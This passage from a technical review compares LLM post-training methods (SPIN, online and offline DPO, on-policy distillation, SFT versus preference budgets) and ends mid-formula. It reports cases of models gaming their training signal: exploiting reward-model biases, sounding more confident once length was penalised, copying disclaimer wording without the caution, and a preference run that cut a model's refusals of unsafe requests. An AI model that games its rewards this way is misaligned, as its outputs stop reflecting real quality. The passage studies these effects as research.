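| SPIN, round 1 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | 63.16 |
| DPO on GPT-4's judgments | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | 61.31 |
| SPIN, round 4, then DPO | 37.98 | 60.07 | 59.68 | 64.05 |

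Successive rounds raised the average by 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points. SFT on the same demonstrations helped much less. In a run from the pretrained Mistral model, the second and third epochs added no more than one point, and another epoch from the Zephyr checkpoint lowered its average. Extra epochs on the first round's pairs also didn't match the second round's result, so both the newly written answers and the additional training seem to have mattered.

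More than three-quarters of the total gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. One published example suggests that the model learned to add disclaimers. When asked how commuters in Southampton usually travel, the starting model gave precise, possibly invented percentages. The demonstration opened with a disclaimer about lacking current data, and after one round the model's answer did too. In another example, the model after three rounds gave a similar disclaimer but then quoted exact growth forecasts, so it may have learned the wording of the disclaimer better than the caution behind it.

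DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 raised the starting model's average by 3.2 points. After four rounds of SPIN, DPO on the same pairs added only 0.9 points. SPIN may therefore provide part of what DPO adds after SFT by reusing the old demonstrations, at least on these benchmarks.

### The target that SPIN shares with SFT

Chen and colleagues prove that once the model's answers follow the demonstrators' distribution $p_D$, no further update can lower the SPIN loss. SFT has the same target. If the Zephyr checkpoint had reached it, SPIN could not have improved the model, so the gains suggest that SFT had stalled before getting there. This inference isn't certain, because a model can also lower the loss on a finite dataset by learning to recognise particular demonstrations.

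Chen and colleagues accept that the demonstrations set a ceiling on SPIN. But their own formula for a round suggests that the model can overshoot its target. If training finds the exact minimum of the loss, the next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_D(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$, a single round would reach $p_D$. Apart from normalisation, each round multiplies the remaining log-difference from $p_D$ by $1-1/\lambda$. At $\lambda=5$, this factor is 0.8, so progress is slow and steady. At $\lambda=0.1$, the value Chen and colleagues used for the first three rounds, the factor is $-9$.

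Suppose demonstrators give a good answer 70% of the time and the model gives it 60% of the time. The ideal next model would give it 62% of the time with $\lambda=5$ and 99% with $\lambda=0.1$. Another round at $\lambda=0.1$ would push the probability down to almost zero. Under this formula, the rounds converge only if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. Real runs are short, use small learning rates and stop well before the loss reaches its minimum, but the calculation shows how SPIN might briefly do better than the demonstrators and why later rounds might become unstable.

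The rejected answers also contribute less than one might expect. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that SPIN with a linear loss has the same average gradient as SFT. This is because the rejected answers come from the model itself, and the probabilities of all its answers always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]=\sum_{y'}\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

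With the logistic loss, every pair has a weight of $\tfrac12$ at the start of a round, so the first step is on average an SFT step scaled by $\lambda/2$. The methods differ later in the round, when the weights vary between pairs and the rejected answers no longer come from the current model.

Pan and colleagues analyse a version of DPO in which the model keeps generating new rejected answers during training. They show that, for small $\beta$, its gradient is close to that of SFT on the chosen answers, with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model. Their results with Tülu support this. With the best UltraFeedback answers as the chosen ones, this form of online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, about two points more than SFT, and was within half a point of SFT on IFEval and GSM8K. Ordinary DPO, with the worst answers in the fixed dataset as the rejected ones, beat online DPO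 by about three points on IFEval, so at least on that benchmark, bad answers from other sources helped more than the model's own.

### Unstable rounds and a stronger SFT baseline

Later work found SPIN less reliable. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran it for five rounds on the base version of Mistral 7B, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did the same from the Zephyr checkpoint. In both cases, the average score peaked in the third round. The table compares SPIN with the replacements these papers propose, SPACE and T-SPIN. Each score is an average over ten benchmarks, but the two papers use different sets of benchmarks.

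| Round | Mistral, SPIN | Mistral, SPACE | Zephyr, SPIN | Zephyr, T-SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48.4 | 48.4 | 38.6 | 38.6 |
| 1 | 48.5 | 50.2 | 40.1 | 39.8 |
| 2 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 39.8 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 49.3 | 51.8 | 41.1 | 42.8 |
| 4 | 48.6 | 52.0 | 40.9 | 43.2 |
| 5 | 48.6 | 52.4 | 40.6 | 43.5 |

Both papers attribute the decline to pairs in which the model's answer has become almost the same as the demonstration. The two log-ratios then cancel, so the loss is constant and has no gradient. But this means such pairs should leave the model unchanged rather than make it worse. Overshooting is another possible cause.

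In *SPACE*, Wang and colleagues also found that SPIN's first round shared a weakness of DPO, making the chosen answers less likely even as the gap widened. SPACE prevents this by scoring each answer separately. With equal numbers of demonstrations and model answers, and with $\ell_\theta=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\ell_\theta(x,y))+\log\sigma(-\ell_\theta(x,y'))\big]$$

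The loss term for a demonstration falls only if that demonstration becomes more likely. The loss reaches its minimum at $p_D$, and no value of $\lambda$ can move the model past it.

In SPIN's second round, nearly half of the demonstrations had a higher log-ratio than the model's own answer but a lower probability. SPIN counted these pairs as correctly ordered, although the model was still more likely to write its own answer. T-SPIN therefore removes the reference model and compares log-probabilities directly. It also adds an answer from the original model to each pair and trains the model to prefer its more recent answer to the original model's.

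The SFT results are the part of the T-SPIN experiments most relevant to the plateau. Wang and colleagues ran two epochs of SFT on all of UltraChat200k and raised Zephyr's average score from 38.6 to 42.0, above SPIN's best of 41.1. Even with only 50,000 demonstrations, SFT came close to that, at 40.7. The full run also raised GSM8K from 25.9 to 42.3, whereas Chen and colleagues had seen it fall slightly after one more epoch on the same dataset.

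The model gained this much from demonstrations it had already seen, so it still had more to learn from imitating them. Some of the gain may have come from learning the prompt format, since the starting model scored only 2.8 on IFEval. Still, the plateau in the original SPIN experiment may be due as much to how Chen and colleagues ran SFT as to the SFT objective. The evidence from Mistral is more favourable to self-play. SFT gains nearly levelled off between 100,000 and 400,000 examples (the largest set contained each example twice), and SPACE did better with 50,000.

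### Online and offline preference training

Offline preference training uses a fixed set of answer pairs. In online training, the model writes both answers in each pair, a judge compares them, and the model writes new pairs as training changes it. SPIN regenerates only the rejected answer in each pair.

*Ministral 3* (2026), the report on a family of small open models from Mistral AI, describes an online DPO stage after SFT. For each prompt, the model writes two answers, and a reward model estimates the probability $p$ that one is better than the other. The loss takes account of the judge's uncertainty by weighting both possible verdicts, which one can write as

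$$-\,p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u)$$

The strength of the update is proportional to $p-\sigma(u)$, so at $u=0$ a pair with $p=0.95$ has nine times as much effect as a pair with $p=0.55$.

The Mistral team found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline variants did, though the report gives no figures for this comparison. Models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, and a fixed dataset from other sources may contain no examples of that fault. Online training let the team catch these loops as they happened and automatically mark the looping answer as the worse one. Online DPO also greatly improved the chat scores of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter reasoning models after reinforcement learning. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's own human evaluations.

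The SFT stage in this recipe trained the student on a stronger teacher's full token probabilities, which provide more information than text alone, yet online DPO still improved the result. Students also learned much more from a preference-trained version of Mistral Medium 3 than from a version with only SFT, and the advantage remained after the students' own preference training. Imitation can therefore pass on some of the benefits of preference training, but apparently not all.

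Online DPO differs from SFT in that it trains on the model's own answers and lowers the probability of some answers. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied these two features separately, on small artificial problems and on full language models. Training only on the best of a model's own answers has only the first feature, and offline DPO has only the second. Each feature generally improved on offline likelihood training, and their benefits were complementary.

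Training on on-policy samples and lowering the probability of worse answers helped most when the starting model rarely gave high-reward answers. If it already gave them often, offline supervised training could be enough. Tajwar and colleagues see support for this in the study by Sharma and colleagues, where GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers. The answers it favoured were already common in the training data, so DPO had less to add.

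Tajwar and colleagues explain the difference between likelihood training and on-policy methods using the two directions of KL divergence. Likelihood training penalises a model for missing any of the good answers, so the model spreads probability over all of them. On-policy methods behave more like minimising the reverse KL, which lets the model concentrate on a few good answers and neglect the rest. This can raise quality faster when training is short, although the answers may become less varied.

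Even a little on-policy data can help if the chosen answers are good. Pan and colleagues mixed rejected answers from the model itself into a fixed UltraFeedback dataset. A 10% share raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen answers were strong, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were weak. A 20% share worked no better in either case.

A falling loss on a fixed dataset also may not mean that the model is improving. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that a lower loss brings a higher expected reward. A model can reduce the loss by making one answer more probable relative to another, even if it would never write either. With on-policy pairs, the loss at least compares answers that the model itself generated.

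A weakness of online training is that it needs a judge that stays reliable as the model's answers change. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO gained about 0.6 on the paper's measure by step 200, while online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes the difference to a feedback loop in which the model learned to exploit the reward model's biases. It also cites the theorem by Pan and colleagues in support, but that theorem assumes the chosen answers are fixed, and here the model wrote all the answers itself.

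### Why judging can be easier than writing

The success of online training is puzzling because the reward model often learns from the same pairs that offline DPO could use directly. Passing the pairs through a reward model can only lose information, and sampling from the language model adds no new information. Swamy and colleagues prove that online and offline training produce the same model under ideal conditions, which include perfect optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same reward functions as the language model.

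Their preferred explanation for the difference in practice is that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. Finding the factors of 8,051 may take many trial divisions, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a rule for recognising good answers may be easier to learn from a limited set of pairs than a rule for writing them. Offline DPO has to learn the rule for writing answers directly, while online training first learns the rule for judging them and then searches only among models that score well under it.

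To test rival explanations, Swamy and colleagues trained open Pythia models to summarise posts. They used DPO for both the online and the offline runs, so a difference in algorithm could not explain the gap. Neither closer control of how far the model moved from its starting point nor a wider range of data for the reward model fully accounted for the online advantage. They found the least evidence against the explanation that judging is easier than writing, though this is weaker than direct proof. If that explanation is right, the online advantage should shrink on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

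They are more sceptical of the argument from compounding errors. A language model can't delete a token it has already written, so practice on its own mistakes doesn't obviously teach it to recover from them. This objection is weaker for models that write long reasoning traces, since they can detect a mistake and correct it later in the trace.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation helps to test whether comparisons are needed at all, because it keeps imitation as the goal but uses the student's own text. The student $\pi_\theta$ writes an answer $\hat y$, and the teacher $\pi_T$ supplies its probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. Training minimises

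$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Developers can calculate this over the whole vocabulary or over the student's most likely tokens. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common version is also the lightest, and uses only the token that the student wrote. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) gives the score for each token in that version:

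$$A_t=\log\pi_T(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.08, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the score is 0.69, and training makes it more likely. Training can therefore penalize the student's own mistakes without preference pairs, and it provides a signal at every token rather than once per answer.

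On-policy distillation is closely related to SFT. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes SFT as distillation on tokens sampled from the teacher, with the KL divergence in the opposite direction. On-policy distillation also resembles reinforcement learning, and *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats it as a special case in which the teacher supplies a reward for every token. But its optimum is still the teacher's distribution, so it changes how the student approaches the teacher without training the student to surpass it.

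The results so far suggest that much of what SFT lacks is training on the student's own text. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation can often beat training on the teacher's answers while using much less data. The finding that RLVR keeps improving models for longer after distillation than after SFT also supports this.

But token-by-token guidance may not show the student how to recover from a mistake. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* therefore has the teacher respond in longer steps, conditioned on what the student has written. The method becomes SFT with the longest steps and approximates ordinary on-policy distillation with the shortest. In the household game ALFWorld, it raised the average success rate by 13.4 points over the ordinary version and also beat SFT.

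These comparisons don't isolate the effect of using the student's text. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) points out that SFT on a teacher's answers often uses only the correct ones, while on-policy distillation passes on everything the teacher does, including its errors. On-policy distillation also assumes that the teacher's next step is worth copying even after text the teacher might never have written. It may help if the teacher and student reason in similar ways. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) cites work that found this similarity important and proposed starting with a period of ordinary off-policy training.

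Developers with a strong teacher may therefore not need preference comparisons, provided they can read the teacher's token probabilities, which many closed models do not expose. A more direct test would be to run on-policy distillation and online DPO from the same checkpoint, using the same strong model as the teacher in the first run and the judge in the second.

When the student is already better than the teacher, copying the teacher's distribution would make the student worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead compares the teacher before and after reinforcement learning, and applies the signal from that difference to the student's own answers. Delta learning also relies on the difference between two models.

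## How should training be divided between demonstrations and preferences?

For training one skill on a limited budget, experiments favour starting with up to about a thousand demonstrations and spending most of the remaining budget on preference pairs. Released models are often trained quite differently. Some use many more demonstrations than preference prompts, and several of the largest recent ones have no separate preference stage.

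### Splitting a fixed budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra and colleagues compared different splits in more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. They used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving GSM8K problems. For each task, they used up to 20,000 training examples, of which 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none were demonstrations for SFT and the rest were preference pairs for DPO.

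With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. The best share of preference pairs grew with the budget, and three pairs for every demonstration was often a good split. The pattern was similar for KTO and DPO.

On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 training examples split into 1,250 demonstrations (25%) and 3,750 preference pairs worked about as well as 20,000 split into 15,000 demonstrations (75%) and 5,000 pairs. Under the power law fitted to Llama 3 8B's mathematics scores, twelve times as many demonstrations should raise the score by about 38%. Most of that advantage seems to disappear after training on a few thousand preference pairs.

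In mathematics, part of the reason may be the choice of problems. The demonstrations were answers to GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems, so a set of 15,000 demonstrations must contain about two answers to each problem. The preference pairs used problems from a different collection. Using more pairs therefore also added new problems, which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA found more useful than extra answers to old ones.

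### The effect of annotation costs

Dividing the data by number of examples assumes that a demonstration and a preference judgment cost the same. For the mathematics data, Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o, at about \$0.0023 per demonstration and \$0.0011 per judgment. At those prices, \$23 buys either 10,000 demonstrations or 1,000 demonstrations and about 18,800 judgments, which strengthens the case for preferences.

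The results were also recalculated for other prices, with demonstrations costing from one-fifth to ten times as much as preference judgments. In most cases it paid to spend more on preferences after some initial SFT. Demonstrations were the better purchase only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than judgments.

The price advantage of judgments is less certain with human annotators. The paper says a demonstration costs one to two times as much as a judgment. But it cites prices of \$0.50 to \$1.00 per demonstration and \$0.67 per judgment, which give a range of about 0.75 to 1.5 times, so at the lower end writing an answer would be cheaper than comparing two.

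The price of a judgment also excludes the cost of producing the answers being judged. The answers in the mathematics pairs came from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already gone through SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, so even the runs with no SFT budget relied on paid demonstrations. A developer without such a model would have to buy demonstrations first or find another model to write the answers.

### The cold-start problem

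When Raghavendra and colleagues skipped SFT and ran DPO directly on base models, the smaller models gained little on any task. Larger models eventually improved at summarisation and instruction following, but only modestly at mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT first improved results on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

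To find out what the model learned from those few demonstrations, the team read 50 GSM8K answers from each version. The base model often replied with a word or a phrase, even though its instructions called for numbered steps. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it attempted more steps but did not learn the exact format, and it often rambled. Its answers averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data and 446 for the model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and then 9,000 pairs.

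One published example asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs \$5 more than two pairs of heels combined, where the heels cost \$33 and \$66. The base model answered \$200. The model trained only with DPO repeated a line about "38 + 0" without reaching an answer. The model trained only with SFT, on 1,000 demonstrations, set out the steps properly but subtracted the \$5 instead of adding it, giving \$94. The model trained with both SFT and DPO gave the correct answer, \$104. SFT supplied the format and DPO seems to have helped with the reasoning, though one problem isn't enough to tell how often that happened.

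One explanation for the cold start is that the KL-regularised optimum only reweights the reference model's answers, so a format that model almost never uses can remain rare. Suppose a solution in the required format has a reward one point higher than any other answer, and $\beta=0.1$. Its odds then rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the base model uses the format once in a million answers, the optimum raises that rate to only 2%. If a little SFT first raises the rate to one in ten, the optimum raises it to above 99.9%.

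Raghavendra and colleagues likewise argue that DPO penalises the model for moving far from its reference model's style. But halving $\beta$ in the same calculation would raise the 2% to 99.8%, while in their experiments lower values of $\beta$ improved mathematics performance only slightly. The penalty is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The preference pairs may also have contributed. Both answers came from a model that had already learned the format, so most pairs probably contained it on both sides. In those pairs, its effects on the DPO gradient largely cancel. The DPO runs also used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, a tenth of the SFT rate, which gave the base model less opportunity to learn a new style.

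Reinforcement learning can avoid this difficulty because the model learns from its own attempts. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes language models, includes a version of Olmo 3 7B called RL-Zero, which the Olmo team trained using reinforcement learning without SFT.

### Forgetting and joint training

Training in sequence may also make a model forget the first stage while it learns the second. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, propose training on demonstrations and preference pairs together. Their goal is to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses, where $\lambda$ sets the importance of preferences:

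$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, with an SFT loss of $(\theta+1)^2$ and a preference loss of $(\theta-1)^2$. Finishing SFT and then preference training leaves $\theta$ at 1, where the SFT loss is 4 and the preference loss is 0. Training on both with equal weight leaves $\theta$ at 0, where each loss is 1, so the average loss is 1 instead of 2. Fernando and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified language model. On some datasets, sequential training stays a fixed distance from the lowest weighted loss however long it runs, while alternating between the two losses closes the gap.

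Calculating both losses at every step increased training time by up to 58% in their experiments. Their first alternative, ALRIGHT, chooses one loss at random for each update, picking DPO with probability $\lambda$, which on average gives the same gradient as the weighted sum. The second, MAXRIGHT, trains on whichever loss is further from its best achievable value after weighting. It compares the two only occasionally to save memory.

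In tests on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the sequentially trained models' answers to a fixed set of reference answers in 57% to 66% of cases. The range was 82% to 88% for models trained jointly by any of the three methods. MMLU scores were less consistent, with ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT each beating sequential training in only two of three settings. The win rates may partly reflect style, because GPT-4 had written the demonstrations and a model that retained more from them could sound more like the judge.

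The theorem and the paper's more detailed experiments, which use a smaller model, Pythia 1B, cover DPO followed by SFT. They therefore have limited bearing on the usual recipe, in which SFT comes first. They are more relevant to developers who fine-tune a finished assistant on new demonstrations. Also, a rise in the SFT loss does not necessarily mean worse answers.

Scores on actual tasks are a better test of whether preference training damages earlier learning. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports them after each training stage for two open models from Swiss public institutions. Both models went through SFT and RLVR before DPO. For the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the average over 37 benchmarks from 55.3 to 61.2. But its score on BigBench-Hard fell from 75.2 to 66.7, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 91.8 to 88.6. The model seems to have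 lost some earlier abilities while improving overall. Without a joint training run for comparison, it is unclear whether training on everything together would have avoided these losses.

### Recipes in recent model reports

Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the two recipes that Blank and colleagues studied, both place DPO between SFT and RLVR. Reports from June 2026 onward show no such agreement. They include *Limite 1B* (2026), which describes a small model; *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence; and *DeepSeek-V4* (June 2026). The sequence for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is taken from *Kimi K3 — Research Notes*, a set of outside study notes by Diogenes / Oratis on the technical report.

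| Model | Post-training stages, in order | Separate preference stage |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, RLVR, online DPO, self-distillation | After RLVR |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | SFT, RLVR, offline DPO, online DPO | After RLVR |
| Limite 1B | Distillation, DPO, then RL and short SFT stages | Before RL |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B and 7B | RL for separate experts, merging, SFT, preference training | Brief, at the end |
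| K2-Horizon 375B | RL for separate experts, merging, SFT | None |
| DeepSeek-V4 | SFT and RL for each specialist, on-policy distillation | None |
| Kimi K3 | SFT, RL for nine experts, on-policy distillation | None listed |

These few reports don't show how common each order is. The three largest models in the table all combine several specialists trained with reinforcement learning. K2-Horizon merges their weights, while the other two are single students trained on the specialists' guidance.

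The budget experiments favoured pairs over demonstrations, but Apertus 1.5 used about 15 times as many demonstrations as preference prompts. Its SFT mixture contains about 3.7 million text conversations, compared with about 243,000 prompts for online DPO. A general assistant has to learn many more formats and skills than a model trained for one task, which may justify some of the difference. The number of prompts also understates the amount of preference training. The 8B model wrote 12 answers to each prompt, and another model scored them all to select the best and worst for a pair. One pass over the prompts therefore produced about 2.9 million scored answers.

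The Apertus team also tested whether reinforcement learning makes preference training redundant. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint, they trained the 8B model in different ways and measured instruction following on IFEval and Multi-IF, a multi-turn test.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| RLVR | 85.8 | 83.0 |
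| RLVR, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO matched RLVR on IFEval, although RLVR used programs that check instructions exactly and online DPO used only a model's judgment of helpfulness. The two together did better than either alone. This agrees with Olmo 3, where RLVR did not fully replace DPO. Offline DPO left IFEval scores unchanged, so how developers collect preferences also matters.

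The overall gain from DPO was smaller on benchmarks the Apertus team had not used to guide development. For the 70B model, DPO added 5.9 points on the development benchmarks but only 0.7 on six held-out ones. For the 8B model, the gains were 5.5 and 2.4 points. However, none of the held-out benchmarks measures open-ended chat, where DPO helped the 70B model most.

K2-Horizon uses preferences more narrowly, to train its smaller models not to repeat themselves. Long training on extended tasks had made these models prone to loops, so the developers collected examples and built preference pairs from them. They then trained the 3.7B and 7B models on these pairs in a short final stage, which the 375B model did not have.

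A training pipeline without DPO can still use judgments of quality. For tasks with no automatic check, the DeepSeek-V4 team used a small set of human annotations to train the model to judge answers against written criteria, then used those judgments as rewards in reinforcement learning. According to the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), that model's post-training also included reinforcement learning on general, coding and agentic tasks.

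Demonstrations can also be used at other stages of training. The 375B K2-Horizon model began reinforcement learning without a separate SFT stage first, but its earlier training had included instruction-following data and examples of agents at work, so a cold start was less of a risk than for an ordinary base model. The developers ran SFT last, to fix remaining weaknesses such as trouble with unfamiliar agent software. That stage took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training.

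## Are the gains real, and what gets worse?

Some of the measured gain from preference training comes from longer and more heavily formatted answers, but studies that control for length still find an improvement. However, DPO can make good answers less likely along with bad ones, and some preference-trained models have become worse at mathematics or at following strict formats while improving elsewhere.

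### Length and the win rate

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the benefit of PPO comes from length. They trained Llama 7B on three preference datasets: WebGPT (answers to open questions), Stack (technical answers) and RLCD (synthetic conversations). They then grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. In a second experiment, they replaced the reward model with a rule that looked only at length:

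$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{|y|}{L}-1\right|$$

With a target length $L$ of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer scores 0.5 and a 156-token answer scores 1, whatever they contain. The win rates below are against the SFT model, as judged by simulated annotators built on OpenAI models.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
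| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length rule | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A length rule that ignored content did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. But the judges responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length rule averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful.

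DPO has the same tendency. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers averaged only three or four tokens longer than the rejected ones, yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. As with the bold headings, training amplified a small difference between preferred and rejected answers far beyond its range in the data.

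To counter this, Park and colleagues subtracted $\alpha|y|$ from the reward and derived the matching DPO loss, which adds $\alpha(|y_c|-|y_r|)$ to $u$. With $\alpha=0.01$, a pair whose chosen answer is 50 tokens longer starts at $u=0.5$, which lowers its weight from 0.50 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. Pairs in which length alone could explain the preference therefore have less influence.

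Some of the corrected models wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO models trained with $\beta=0.5$, which had stayed closer to the reference model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the corrected models' win rates were still higher by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries, a difference that length cannot explain. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise reports better performance from a modified DPO with answers 10 to 40% shorter.

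### Biases that length control misses

The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval changes the ranking of models substantially. The win rate of an older GPT-4 model, whose answers averaged little more than half the baseline's length, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Dubois and colleagues found that the models that fell furthest were open ones trained with human feedback, which suggests that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

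The length correction depends on having both long and short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this. If preference training makes nearly every answer longer than the baseline's, the regression has to extrapolate to estimate how the model would have done at equal length.

Length control also does not correct for formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), five models compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Formatting bias is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. A similar score for length compares an answer with an expanded version about 2.8 times as long.

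| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Without ties, a bias of 0.76 would give the formatted answer an 88% win rate when the content is the same. Two human annotators preferred the formatted answer only 57% of the time on 30 of the pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The samples are small and the judges date from 2024 and 2025, but the variation between judges matters for any comparison between studies. A correction that suits a judge that favours long answers could penalise the wrong model when the judge favours short ones.

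Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

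Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to correlated features. A reward model may give higher scores to both length and confidence, and once length is penalised heavily enough, sounding confident becomes the easier way to score highly. Testing on a fixed set of answers can't reveal this, because the change appears only in what the trained model writes. They reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out this substitution. They demonstrated the effect using reinforcement learning on one small model, so its size under DPO is unknown.

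A judge may also miss errors entirely, as happened with the judge that preferred the less accurate model's answers to GSM8K problems. Controlling for length would not correct that preference if it was based on style.

### How both answers can become less likely

The DPO loss can fall even when both answers become less likely. Suppose a model gives the chosen answer a probability of 30% and the rejected one 20%, with the other 50% spread over all other answers. After training, these probabilities are 15%, 1% and 84%. The log-ratio is $\log(0.15/0.30)=-0.69$ for the chosen answer and $\log(0.01/0.20)=-3.00$ for the rejected one. The gap is 2.30, so with $\beta=0.1$ the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.58, even though the chosen answer is half as likely as before.

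Whether this matters depends on which answers gained the 34 points that the chosen answer lost. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

They found both kinds in a very small experiment that ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose.

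The same problem can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace the falling probabilities to the way DPO pushes down rejected answers. A language model computes a score $z_j$ for each possible next token $j$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities $\pi_j$. A training step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of a rejected token $r$ changes the scores by

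$$\Delta z_r=-\eta\,(1-\pi_r),\qquad \Delta z_j=\eta\,\pi_j\quad\text{for every other token } j$$

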